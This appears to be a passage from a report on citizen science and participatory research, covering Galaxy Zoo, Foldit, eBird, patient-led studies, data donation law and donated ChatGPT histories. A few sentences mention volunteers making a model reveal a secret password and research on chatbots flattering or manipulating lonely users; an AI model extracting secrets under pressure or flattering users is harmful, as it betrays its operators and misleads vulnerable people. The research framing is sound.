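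- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- All five are right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The multipliers 10 and 5 count the ways of choosing which volunteers are right. The three probabilities add up to about 84%. With 15 volunteers the majority is right about 95% of the time, and with 39 more than 99%. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result, now called the jury theorem, in 1785. If each person is right only 40% of the time, adding people makes the majority less accurate. The majority is then right 32% of the time in a group of five and 21% in a group of 15.

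The assumption of independence does most of the work. Imagine that volunteers are still right 70% of the time on average, but a fifth of the images are misleading. On those images only 20% of people answer correctly, and on the rest 82.5% do. Extra volunteers now help very little:

| Number of volunteers | Majority is right if all images are equally hard | Majority is right if a fifth of the images mislead most people |
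|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 78% |
| 15 | 95% | 80% |
| 39 | Over 99% | 80% |

In the last column, even a million volunteers would get the misleading fifth wrong, and they would agree with each other while doing so.

In Galaxy Zoo, volunteers often agreed that a small or distant spiral galaxy was elliptical because its arms were too faint to see. Lintott, Schawinski and colleagues (2010) corrected for this in *Galaxy Zoo 1* by comparing distant galaxies with nearby ones of the same size and brightness, and assuming that both groups had the same true mix of shapes. They attribute the error to the limits of the photographs, so professional astronomers looking at the same images would presumably have made it too.

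Volunteers also misjudged the direction of some galaxies' spiral arms. There is no obvious reason for one direction to be more common, but the clean catalogue contained 18,471 anticlockwise spirals and only 17,100 clockwise ones, a gap far too large to be chance. Land, Slosar and colleagues (2008), in *Galaxy Zoo*, tested whether the excess was real by showing volunteers mirror images. If the sky held more anticlockwise spirals, the mirror images should have shown more clockwise ones, but volunteers still chose anticlockwise more often. When the team kept only galaxies that passed the 80% rule both before and after mirroring, they counted 739 in each direction.

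Hayes, Davis and Silva (2016), in *On the nature and correction of the spurious S-wise spiral galaxy winding*, found that the excess of anticlockwise spirals persisted even among galaxies on which every volunteer agreed. Volunteers almost never disagreed about the direction once they saw arms. But when it was unclear whether a galaxy had arms, they were slightly more likely to see them if they ran anticlockwise. The excess vanished when a program selected the spirals without using their direction, even though humans still judged the direction. Nobody has established whether the bias comes from human vision or the design of the website.

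The jury theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. Whether a galaxy has arms doesn't depend on what people think. But if nine of 15 people think that a chatbot's joke is acceptable and six find it cruel, the six aren't necessarily wrong. Asking more people would give a better estimate of how many in that population approve of the joke, but it wouldn't help establish whether the joke is acceptable, and another population might vote the other way.

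Techniques that remove errors can therefore do harm when people disagree about values. The Galaxy Zoo team tried giving more weight to volunteers who usually agreed with the majority. This made little difference to the galaxy classifications, but in a survey about values it would reduce the weight of minority views. It is safer to publish the share of votes in every category, as the team later did. They had learned that a fixed threshold can mislead even on factual questions, because every galaxy with at least 40% of its votes for "merger" was a merger, and a higher threshold could have excluded some of them.

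### Foldit

A protein is a chain of molecules that folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. In the mid-2000s, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington used volunteers' home computers to calculate these shapes, and a screen saver showed the work in progress. In an interview, *Protein designer David Baker*, he recalls that some volunteers wrote in to say they could do better than the computer. The laboratory turned the problem into a game, Foldit, in which players pull and twist a protein on screen and a program scores the result.

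Foldit doesn't need most players to agree, because one excellent solution is enough and the score helps researchers find it. In 2011, scientists solved the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus using a model built by players, as *High-resolution structure of a retroviral protease folded as a monomer* reports. Five years later, *Determining crystal structures through crowdsourcing and coursework* described a contest among trained crystallographers, undergraduates, computer algorithms and Foldit players. A team of Foldit players won. *Building de novo cryo-electron microscopy structures collaboratively with citizen scientists* reports that players finished four structures in less than 48 hours, often by folding the protein by hand and then running small programs they had written.

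AI systems such as AlphaFold have since taken over much of the original task of predicting protein shapes. But AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures that contains many errors, and players now help to correct it. In *Reconstructing biological molecules with help from video gamers*, Petrides, Joosten and colleagues (2025) gave players 58 structures, most chosen for their poor quality. Players submitted about 80,000 solutions per puzzle. The researchers ran the best solutions and the original entries through a standard refinement program and compared the results.

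Starting from the players' version improved the overall quality score in 43 of the 58 cases. This score measures whether the structure is chemically plausible, for example whether atoms overlap. Fit to the experimental data showed no clear trend, improving significantly in four cases and worsening significantly in another four. The game's score strongly rewards plausible geometry, so players mostly improved that. Petrides and colleagues therefore added an automatic check that compares both versions with the data before either enters their improved archive. Anyone who pays the public by a fixed score to find faults in an AI system should expect participants to focus mostly on what the score rewards.

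### eBird

eBird, run by the Cornell Lab of Ornithology, collects lists of the birds that people see. The volunteers decide where to go, when and for how long, which keeps birdwatching enjoyable but produces uneven data. Usually only one person or party reports a given sighting, so the project cannot take a vote. It relies on expert review and statistics instead.

According to *eBird*, local experts set a maximum plausible count for every species in each region and month. If someone reports 40 of a bird that normally appears in twos, the software immediately prompts them to confirm the entry. If they do, the record goes to a regional reviewer. Kelling, Fink and colleagues (2015), in *Taking a ‘Big Data’ approach to data quality in a citizen science project*, report that the filters flagged about 5% of observations, and that more than 950 experts reviewed these and marked about half invalid.

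Review can catch reports of unlikely birds, but it cannot detect birds that volunteers missed. A beginner may overlook a distant swift, and many volunteers stay near roads and towns. eBird therefore asks volunteers how long they searched, how far they walked and whether they listed every species they noticed. A complete list also shows which species the person did not find. Kelling and colleagues combined this information with data on the local habitat to estimate what a single observer would have seen on a one-kilometre walk between seven and eight in the morning, at places across North America. They also measured each volunteer's skill by estimating how many species that person would find in an hour.

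With such corrections, the records can answer questions about areas too large for any team of professionals to survey on foot. Johnston, Rodewald and colleagues (2025), in *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant*, estimated trends for 495 species between 2007 and 2021. The study used more than 36 million lists and found that 75% of species were declining overall, although 97% were increasing in some places and decreasing in others, according to The Wildlife Society's *Where are North American bird populations disappearing?* Birding Wire (2026) reports that eBird passed two billion observations in June 2025.

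### AIDS activists and drug trials

In the 1980s people with AIDS were dying while they waited for treatments, and drug trials were often their only way to get one. The sociologist Steven Epstein studied how they responded in *The Construction of Lay Expertise* (1995) and *Impure Science* (1996). The first large trial of AZT gave half its patients a placebo, and researchers stopped it in 1986 after 19 people on placebo and one on AZT had died. In this and later trials, some patients had their capsules analysed to find out what they were taking. Others shared their pills or secretly took other medicines.

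Activists, many of them in the group ACT UP, argued that such trials were bad science as well as cruel. If desperate people have good reason to break the rules, the data will be unreliable. A trial that excludes women, drug users and anyone on other medication also reveals little about many of the people who will take the drug. The activists taught themselves virology and trial design, and in 1989 they handed out their own research agenda at an international AIDS conference in Montreal. Susan Ellenberg, a statistician who worked on the US government's AIDS trials, read a copy and was surprised at how sensible much of it was. She and her colleagues began meeting with the activists.

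Activists later won seats on the committees that planned government trials. Many trials admitted a wider range of patients and allowed them to take medicines for other infections. Doctors in San Francisco also tested an inhaled drug against a deadly pneumonia by comparing three doses, without a placebo group. The Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1989 based on their trial.

Some of the activists' demands looked worse in hindsight. They had pressed regulators to approve drugs based on laboratory measures, such as counts of immune cells, instead of waiting for data on deaths. In 1993 the Concorde trial found that people who started AZT early had higher cell counts but didn't live longer. Some activists then called for larger and slower trials, and others accused them of blocking access to medicine. Epstein also observes that most of the activists who became experts were white,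 middle-class, well-educated men, who didn't share all the problems of other people with AIDS.

Epstein's evidence consists of documents and interviews, so it can't show how quickly the trials would have changed without the activists. But it does explain how patients could improve a trial without running the statistics, since they knew that participants were cheating and why.

### The lithium study on PatientsLikeMe

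In early 2008 an Italian team reported that lithium seemed to slow amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerves that control movement and usually kills within a few years. None of the team's 16 patients on lithium died within 15 months, while nearly a third of the 28 not taking it did. Lithium was a cheap, familiar psychiatric drug, and many people with ALS persuaded their doctors to prescribe it. Humberto Macedo, a Brazilian with the disease, and Karen Felzer, whose father had it, organised an effort to track the results.

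Much of the tracking took place on PatientsLikeMe, a commercial website founded by the family of a man with ALS. Members regularly used a standard questionnaire to score abilities such as speaking, walking and swallowing. Paul Wicks and three colleagues at the company analysed the records in *Accelerated clinical discovery using self-reported patient data collected online and a patient-matching algorithm* (2011).

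The main difficulty was that patients had chosen whether to take lithium. ALS progresses at very different speeds, so if people with a slower form had been more likely to try the drug, it would have looked effective even if it did nothing. The team therefore matched each of 149 people who took lithium with several who didn't (447 in all) whose illness had followed a similar course until then. They found no effect on progression twelve months after treatment began. Randomised trials also showed no effect.

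This is an impressive result for volunteers' records, but it is a single case. The patients knew they were taking lithium and rated themselves, which could have exaggerated a benefit. The analysis could cast doubt on a very large effect, but a small one would have been much harder to separate from the remaining differences between the groups.

### The long COVID survey

In spring 2020, doctors expected most people with mild COVID-19 to recover within about two weeks. Members of an online support group who were ill for longer began to survey one another, and some of them founded the Patient-Led Research Collaborative. The founders were patients with research skills, so they wrote the questions, recruited the respondents and analysed the answers themselves.

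Hannah Davis, Gina Assaf and colleagues published the group's larger survey as *Characterizing long COVID in an international cohort* (2021). They analysed answers from 3,762 people in 56 countries whose symptoms had lasted at least 28 days. They asked about 203 symptoms and tracked 66 of those symptoms over seven months. The most common complaints after six months were fatigue, symptoms that worsened after exertion, and cognitive problems. About 45% of respondents had reduced their working hours, and another 22% were not working because of their illness.

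Only 1,020 respondents had a positive test for the virus or its antibodies. The researchers deliberately included the others because many people who fell ill in early 2020 could not get a test, but some of them may have had a different illness. Most respondents were white women, and many came from support groups, which people who recover quickly have little reason to join. The long questionnaire may also have put off the sickest people. The survey could therefore show what long COVID was like and which symptoms doctors had been missing, but not what share of infected people would develop it.

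| Case | Who set the question? | Who supplied the evidence? | Who analysed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy Zoo | Astronomers | Volunteers classified photographs | Astronomers |
| Foldit | Biochemists | Players built structures | Biochemists, with automatic scoring |
| eBird | Ornithologists | Birdwatchers, checked by regional experts | Ornithologists |
| AIDS trials | Doctors and officials, under pressure from activists | Patients in trials | Professional researchers |
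| Lithium in ALS | Patients and relatives, following an Italian study | Patients | Company researchers |
| Long COVID | Patients | Patients | Patients with research skills |

### Who takes part, and for how long?

In all three citizen-science projects, a few people do much of the work. The typical Galaxy Zoo volunteer made about 30 classifications, but a small number of volunteers made more than 100,000 each. In one region of the eastern United States, Kelling and colleagues found that the most skilled quarter of eBird's observers submitted an average of 126 lists each, compared with 36 for the least skilled quarter. One Foldit player, known as Galaxie, had the highest score in ten of Petrides's 58 puzzles. This hardly matters for Foldit, because the quality of a structure doesn't depend on who built it. Galaxy Zoo limited the problem by counting one vote per person per galaxy. If a survey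 of values let people answer as often as they liked, its most enthusiastic respondents could decide the result.

Whether unrepresentative volunteers are a problem also depends on the question. Volunteers' backgrounds matter little when they classify galaxies, because they all see the same spiral arms. Where birdwatchers live affects which birds they report, but eBird can correct for much of this because it records where and how long they searched. The long COVID survey had no comparable record of the people who never heard of it, and statistical weighting can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured.

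Even a demographically balanced group may lack the right experience. In *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, Staley, Elliott and colleagues (2021) describe a panel of people with Parkinson's disease, varied in age, gender and ethnicity, whom a charity asked to review a device for managing medicines. The panel disliked the device because it was too big to carry around. But it was designed for people who were largely housebound, and they had been enthusiastic about it, whereas everyone on the panel had been well enough to travel to London. Staley and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for people with experience of the specific problem. For decisions about the public interest, such as how to divide research money between diseases, they instead prefer citizens with no stake in the outcome.

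Volunteers' interest also fades. Galaxy Zoo's rate of classification jumped when the team sent out newsletters, and Zooniverse, the platform that grew out of the project, later tested whether well-timed messages could stop volunteers from leaving. Those who stay may change their behaviour. During the test with mirrored images, volunteers became more cautious and cast about 3% fewer votes for spirals, so Land and her colleagues compared only votes from the same period. Researchers who compare volunteers' ratings of a new AI model in June with their ratings of the old one in January could mistake a change in the volunteers for a difference between the models. They could avoid this by mixing some of the old model's answers into the new batch.

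### How AI has changed the volunteers' position

About a third of Zooniverse's projects now use machine learning. Some use a program to remove blank images before volunteers see them, and others use volunteers' answers to train a program that is supposed to take over the task. Volunteers began to raise concerns on the message boards about ownership, agency, transparency and trust, according to Zooniverse's *Ethical Considerations for Machine Learning in Public-Engaged Research* (2025), and the platform set out to write rules with their help.

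*A New AI Ethics Framework for Zooniverse* (Burgess and Blickhan, 2026) describes how Zooniverse consulted its volunteers on the framework. With money from the Kavli Foundation, Zooniverse held four online workshops in 2025 for its leaders, outside experts, researchers and volunteers. There was room for only "a few volunteers" (Zooniverse, *Who's who in the Zoo*, 2025), so before each workshop the organisers also sent a survey to everyone on the mailing list, and the answers shaped the agenda. The first three surveys drew more than 1,000, 1,400 and 1,300 responses, and the last drew 635. Workshop participants then commented on drafts, and several project teams tried out the recommendations before the framework appeared in September 2026.

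The volunteers' main worry was that AI would make the data worse. They also mentioned its environmental impact and privacy. Their attitudes ranged from excitement to mistrust. Many objected to treating a simple sorting algorithm and generative AI as the same thing. Burgess and Blickhan don't present the surveys as a study of volunteers' opinions, so we can't tell from the responses how common each view is.

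The framework that Zooniverse published has five principles:

- Be transparent about where projects and the platform use AI.
- Let volunteers make an informed choice of projects, and consider what they get out of taking part.
- Require teams to show that they follow clear guidelines before an official project can launch.
- Keep talking with volunteers and respond as attitudes change.
- Build on existing work about AI and participatory research.

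Under the framework, teams must say who is responsible for data quality, which techniques they use, when and where they use them, and why. "We will use the resulting data to train a model" is not detailed enough. Teams should also avoid giving all the easy images to a machine, because newcomers may then find the remaining work too difficult.

Zooniverse doesn't allow volunteers to use chatbots to help them classify unless a project permits it, because researchers come to the platform for human input. Chatbot use could also make majority votes less reliable. If 15 volunteers consult the same chatbot, they may all repeat its mistake, and their votes would then be worth little more than one.

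The volunteers' concerns had less effect on the reuse of data. Some feared that companies would feed their work into private AI models. But most respondents to the fourth survey preferred open data to closed if they had to choose, and Zooniverse kept its policy that projects must normally release classifications within two years of launch. It admits that it has little control over what happens to them afterwards. Its guidance for project teams also lets researchers adopt AI they hadn't planned to use, as long as they report it, and doesn't require existing projects to update their descriptions.

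The leadership makes the final decisions and will review the framework every year. Volunteers can complain, ask questions or leave a project, but they have no vote. This is mostly consultation, but it is fairly serious because it produced rules that bind new projects.

### What carries over to AI systems?

Galaxy Zoo's methods suit factual questions about an AI system's output, such as whether a summary contains a claim that is missing from the original. Several people can judge the same transcript independently, and researchers can include test items with known answers. Researchers can also adapt the mirror test by swapping the order of two chatbot answers to check whether raters favour whichever is on the left.

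Foldit's approach works when someone can check a result without trusting the person who found it. If a volunteer makes a model reveal a password it was supposed to keep secret, one success proves the weakness. No comparable check exists for whether a chatbot has been manipulative over several months.

The most useful lesson from eBird may be to record how much time people spend observing, and to include the days when nothing unusual happens. A website that collects only complaints about chatbots can't show how often things go wrong, just as a list of rare bird sightings can't show how rare the birds are. Researchers would also need to know how much each person used the system and to see the ordinary conversations.

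The lessons of patient-led research apply best to choosing research questions. People with long COVID knew which symptoms to ask about before most doctors did, and people who rely on a chatbot for company may know what to ask about it. Researchers would still have to find people with relevant experience and plan a fair comparison, as in the lithium study.

Research on chatbots lacks other conditions behind these successes. Galaxies don't change while people classify them, but a company can alter a chatbot overnight, and two users who ask it the same thing may get different answers. Galaxy Zoo could also show a photograph to 38 strangers because it contained no private information, whereas few people would let that many strangers read their private conversations.

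## How does data donation work?

In data donation, a person obtains the records that a company keeps about her and chooses which, if any, to send to a research team. So far, social scientists have mostly used the method to study social media, partly because companies have restricted other ways of getting data. Boutopoulou (2026) reports in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that X ended free data access for academics in 2023 and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Donated records can also include data that those sources rarely covered, such as searches, viewing histories and private messages.

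### One donation, step by step

In the European Union, data donation relies on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Article 20 lets them get a machine-readable copy of the data they provided and pass it to someone else. Regulators read "provided" to include records of a person's activity, but not what the company inferred from those records. Keusch (2024) points to similar laws in California and Brazil.

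Suppose a woman in Utrecht joins a study of what people watch on YouTube. She asks the platform for her data download package, the file of personal records that it must give her, and chooses the file's format and the period it covers. The file may arrive in minutes or days, and may contain years of searches, comments and logins in a format meant for software.

Some early studies asked donors to upload the whole file. Boeschoten, de Schipper and colleagues (2023), in *Port*, describe a free tool that avoids this. Researchers write a short program for their study, and it runs in the donor's browser. The program checks that she has picked the right file, extracts the records the study needs and shows them in a table. She can delete any row before clicking "Yes, donate" or "No". The researchers receive nothing from her file before she agrees, and if she deleted something, they learn that she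 did but not what it was.

The program can also summarise or filter the records first. In one example, it reduced a phone's location history to the distance its owner travelled each month by each means of transport. In another, the donor of a WhatsApp group chat picked her own name from a list so the program could discard messages from people who had not agreed to take part.

Dona is a tool for donating messaging data from WhatsApp, Facebook and Instagram. It replaces every name with a code and keeps only the time and word count of each message, as the Psychonomic Society's *Donate your messaging data without donating your secrets* explains. In return, donors get charts of their own messaging habits. Dona's developers could tell from these records whether both people in a chat wrote roughly the same amount, how evenly donors spread their messages across contacts and whether messages came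 in bursts.

Zhao, Magu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* that researchers can't tell support from hostility using only the times and lengths of messages. A study of whether a chatbot flatters lonely users would need the words themselves. The most private tool may remove what researchers want to study, so they can't choose a tool on privacy alone.

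With either tool, the researchers still choose the question and write the extraction program, so most donors are contributors only in a limited sense.

### Recording what users see

A data download package contains what the platform stored and agreed to release. It often leaves out posts a person scrolled past and videos she ignored. A browser extension, a small program she adds to her web browser, can record these by copying parts of each page as it loads.

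Extensions collect nothing from before they were installed, whereas a package includes past activity. They also run in the background, so a donor is less likely to review each item before it leaves her computer. According to the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics' *Beyond Red Teaming* (2023), capturing phone use with an extension is nearly impossible, especially on iPhones. A package covers activity on all of a person's devices.

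### What users revealed about social media

In early 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, studied which pictures Instagram favours. Twenty-six volunteers installed its browser extension and followed some of 37 professional content creators. About 21% of the 1,737 posts the creators published between February and May contained pictures of women in bikinis or underwear or of bare-chested men, but such posts made up 30% of what the volunteers saw from these creators. AlgorithmWatch could make this comparison because it knew both what the creators had published and what the volunteers saw. Facebook, which owns Instagram, called the research flawed. With so few volunteers, the study could not show whether Instagram favoured bare skin in general or had predicted what these particular people would like.

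The Markup, an American news outlet, paid more than 1,000 Facebook users across the United States to run Citizen Browser, a separate application that regularly saved what Facebook showed them. Software removed identifying details before journalists saw the data. In October 2020 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that Facebook no longer recommended political groups, but The Markup found that the recommendations continued in December. Almost a quarter of the 100 groups that Facebook suggested most often to Trump voters on the panel were political. Facebook later blamed technical problems. A few clear cases can disprove a claim that something has stopped, so the panel did not need to represent the whole country to test Zuckerberg's statement.

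Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, made more use of its volunteers' judgment. Its RegretsReporter extension let people report YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people installed it, and they reported 3,362 videos between July 2020 and May 2021. YouTube had recommended 71% of these. That figure proves little on its own, since YouTube had said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for more than 70% of viewing time. A more informative finding was that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for.

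Mozilla then ran an experiment to find out whether users could stop unwanted recommendations. It added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube for 22,722 people. The extension randomly assigned them to groups, and in each group the button sent YouTube a different signal. In the control group it sent nothing. Mozilla analysed more than 500 million recommendations and estimated how often YouTube still suggested videos similar to the rejected ones:

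| Signal sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented, compared with no signal |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube replied that it doesn't intend these controls to block whole topics, which is a fair objection to counting every similar video as a failure. Still, someone who clicks "Not interested" may well expect more than an 11% reduction. This is the strongest of the three projects because random assignment made its groups comparable, even though people who install a Mozilla extension are unusual.

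Donated records can also show how exposure to content differs between users. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, analysed donations from TikTok, Facebook and Instagram users and found that 10% of users saw about half of all gambling content. An average across all users would not have shown this concentration.

### How Facebook responded

Browser extensions work without the platform's permission, and Facebook tried to stop two of them. In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy at New York University launched the Ad Observatory. Thousands of volunteers installed its extension, which copied the political ads they saw and Facebook's explanation of why it showed them each ad. Facebook's public archive of political ads did not include this targeting information.

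In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, Facebook demanded that the researchers shut the project down. In August 2021 it disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its research tools. It said that the extension collected data about people who had not consented, and it cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The researchers replied that those people were advertisers. Mozilla had examined the extension's code and found that it did not collect users' personal posts. An FTC official then wrote to Zuckerberg that the settlement did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

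AlgorithmWatch had meanwhile started a larger Instagram project with about 1,500 volunteers. In May 2021 Facebook told the group it was breaking the terms of service and warned of "more formal engagement" if they could not settle the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue, ended the project in July and deleted the data. Facebook denied that it had threatened legal action. Platforms have good reason to be wary of software that harvests data from their users, since that is how Cambridge Analytica obtained millions of Facebook profiles. But both research projects recorded only the screens of people who had volunteered.

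### Who agrees and who finishes?

Downloading a file from a platform's own website avoids most of these disputes, but it requires more work from the donor, and many people who agree to donate never do. In December 2021, Keusch, Pankowska and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Have Two Minutes to Talk about Your Data?*, asked 913 German Facebook users for two small files covering three months. Of these, 725 were willing and 345 succeeded, which is 48% of the willing and 38% of everyone asked. Of the 41 people who explained why they had failed, 83% mentioned technical problems. The success rate may be lower among the general public, because everyone in the study had already let researchers install tracking software on one of their devices.

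Other studies have had lower rates. Some of the figures below come from the earlier research that Keusch and colleagues review.

| Records requested | People asked | Share who donated |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook files, Germany | 913 | 38% |
| Instagram files, Dutch adolescents | 388 | 26% |
| Files from any of four platforms, Germany | 2,318 | 13% |
| Screenshots of phone use, Netherlands | 404 | 11% |
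| Various digital records, Netherlands | About 4,600 | 11% |
| Health app data, Germany | 2,040 | 3% of iPhone owners, under 1% of Samsung owners |

People are less likely to complete a donation when researchers ask for more data. In *How Much Data Should I Request?* (2026), researchers randomly asked some Facebook and Instagram users for one year of records and others for their entire history. The second group was less likely to finish. The researchers think the main reason was slow delivery rather than privacy concerns, because platforms take longer to prepare large files and people give up while they wait.

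A low rate doesn't always distort the results. The error in an average depends on how many people are missing and on how different they are:

Error = share who don't donate × (donors' average − non-donors' average)

Suppose 13% of people donate their data, and donors spend 60 minutes a day on social media while everyone else spends 40. The true average is 42.6 minutes, so the donors' average is 17.4 minutes too high (0.87 × 20). If both groups spent the same amount of time, there would be no error, even with only 13% donating. Researchers can seldom see non-donors' records, so *Digital trace data collection through data donation* (2020) recommends also giving everyone a questionnaire. The answers at least show some of the ways donors differ from non-donors.

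In the Netherlands, Ernesto de León and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by inviting about 4,600 members of a representative panel to donate their data, and 500 did. *How Representative Are Data Donations?* (Bruns, 2026) summarises the results from a conference talk. Donors were older, better educated, more skilled with technology and more trusting of science. Relationships between people's characteristics and their online behaviour were often similar among donors and in the full panel, but a few correlations changed direction. This suggests that donated data are safer for studying how two things are related than for estimating how common something is.

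### What is missing from a donation?

Even a successful donation is incomplete. *Longitudinal Data Donation Behavior and Data Omission across Four Social Media Platforms*, the German study of 2,318 people (see table), found that TikTok typically supplied three months of viewing history and Instagram only seven days, so a fair comparison of the two could cover only a week. Platforms can also change the files without warning. Facebook did so during the study's second round, and the researchers' program failed to extract usable data from an unknown number of donations.

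Some donors then delete part of what is left. In the first round, 40 of 297 donors deleted at least one entry. Across both rounds, the donors who deleted entries were 31 years old on average, compared with 38 for the others. They often deleted a lot, for example about 80% of the entries in the Facebook categories they edited. They mostly removed searches, comments and the names of people they followed.

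None of the TikTok donors deleted their viewing history. The study suggests that this was because the file listed only links and times, which reveal little at first glance. But researchers can open the links and see exactly what someone watched. Port's table is therefore only a partial safeguard, since people are unlikely to delete entries they don't recognise as revealing. In *Meaningful informed consent?*, Groot Kormelink, Houwing and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people to think aloud while inspecting their own data. Participants liked being able to delete entries, but some overlooked the function or did not know what to look for.

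In the study, researchers asked people to donate twice, about six months apart, and 68% of the first donors did not donate again. Among those who donated twice, hardly anyone deleted entries both times. These repeat donors may have come to trust the researchers, or the more cautious donors may have left.

### Access under European law

European researchers can also ask the companies for data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services. The article applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated. *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Researchers can ask a company directly for publicly accessible data, such as public posts. For restricted data, they must apply to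 a national regulator, which vets them and their project and can then require the company to provide access. Vetted projects must concern "systemic risks", for example to elections, fundamental rights or children's health.

The vetted route opened in October 2025 and is demanding. In *If at first you don't succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe how their team applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The Irish regulator rejected the request after about 80 working days because it failed five of seven criteria. The documents meant to prove that the team members were university researchers were not accepted because they were in the wrong language. Goanta and Iamnitchi still support the strict standard because the data are so sensitive, but they advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers and security staff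 from the start.

Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). The Commission has also begun to enforce the rules on public data, and it fined X partly for obstructing researchers. Successful applicants still depend on data that the company prepares. A Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS* acknowledged that researchers will need to check such data against other sources. Donated data could be one of those sources because it comes from users.

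### Do these rights cover chatbots?

Article 40 now covers one major chatbot, ChatGPT, at least in part. The European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, and its new duties begin in January 2027, according to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can answer from its model alone or search the web.

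Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the designation clearly covers the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but that it is unclear whether it covers ordinary chat. They argue that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, researchers may get data on which news sites ChatGPT cites but nothing on how it talks to a distressed teenager. The route for public data won't help much either, since most conversations are private.

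The GDPR is broader in this respect because it applies to services of any size. People in the EU can request their conversations from any chatbot company that holds them as personal data. Researchers at Utrecht University have already used Port to collect students' ChatGPT histories. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse this right for purposes other than protecting their data, and a company might try to use that to refuse requests made for research.

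### Protection in the United States

No American federal law appears to specifically protect donation tools or the people who build them. The main risk used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law under which breaking a website's terms could arguably be a crime. In 2020 a federal court in Washington held that researchers who merely broke such terms would not violate it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, a case about a police officer who misused a database he was allowed to search.

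Companies can still sue for breach of contract. The data firm hiQ persuaded an appeals court in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably wasn't hacking, but hiQ later lost because it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. A platform can also close a researcher's account without going to court, as Facebook did to Edelson. Senators proposed legal protection for researchers in the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, first released in 2021, but the NYU Center for Social Media & Politics reported two years later that the bill had made little progress.

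Donating a downloaded file is safer than using an extension, because no outside software accesses the platform. Residents of California and some other states have a legal right to such a file. Other Americans mostly depend on companies choosing to offer the download to everyone.

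## What have donated chatbot conversations shown?

Researchers outside the AI companies have obtained records of chatbot conversations in five main ways. These differ in how much users know about the collection and how much say they have in it, and each over-represents certain kinds of people and conversations.

### Five ways to obtain conversations

WildChat offered the public a free chatbot, built on OpenAI's models, in exchange for permission to record and share the conversations. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) counts 4.7 million conversations from 2.6 million users. About 95% of the users had only one conversation, so the collection reveals little about how each person's use changes over time.

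ShareLM is a browser plug-in that lets people share conversations from the chatbots they already use. Users can rate the replies and delete a conversation before it leaves their computer. ShareChat instead gathered conversations from links that users had made public. Someone who publishes a link to show a friend a recipe probably wasn't thinking about research.

The other two methods collect conversations after they have ended. For the InVivoGPT dataset, Karnam and colleagues asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere have collected histories from people who say a chatbot harmed them.

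| Source of the conversations | When does the user learn of the research? | What can the user decide? |
|---|---|---|
| Free access in exchange for logs (WildChat) | Before typing | Whether to use the service |
| Sharing plug-in (ShareLM) | Before typing | Whether to install it, and what to delete |
| Public links (ShareChat) | Possibly never | Whether to publish the link |
| Legal access request (InVivoGPT) | After most of the conversations | Whether to donate, and which optional files to add |
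| Donation after harm | After the conversations | Whether to come forward, and what to upload |

The people in ShareChat are research subjects, because they never knowingly gave their conversations to a study. WildChat's users knowingly gave theirs, but they could only accept or refuse the terms. The people who used ShareLM or donated their histories had more control over their data and count as contributors in a limited sense, though they, like the others, did not choose the research questions.

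The data also depend on when people learn of the research. Someone who knows that strangers will read her messages may not mention her divorce. Karnam and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer conversations written before people had heard of the study. But someone who decides afterwards whether to donate knows what her conversations contain, and may withhold the embarrassing ones or refuse altogether.

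### What 300 ChatGPT histories show

Karnam and colleagues recruited their donors through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. The team paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for optional extras such as uploaded files. Half the donors lived in the United States and presumably relied on OpenAI offering the same download there.

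The donors supplied 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. These contain 825,000 turns, each consisting of one user message and one reply. The team had GPT-4o label the topics, any personal information and the role ChatGPT played. They chose an OpenAI model so that no other company would see the conversations.

Health was the most common topic, with 10% of conversations, followed by finance with 9%. Mental health accounted for about 6%. Several measures of social use rose after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024:

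| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Donors who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month | About 40% | Nearly 70% |
| Average share of a donor's turns in which ChatGPT was a companion | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| ChatGPT's replies that contained human-like language | 30% | About 60% |
| Donors who disclosed personal data | 60–70% | Over 90% |
| Conversations in which the donor followed a suggestion from ChatGPT | 11% | Almost 50% |

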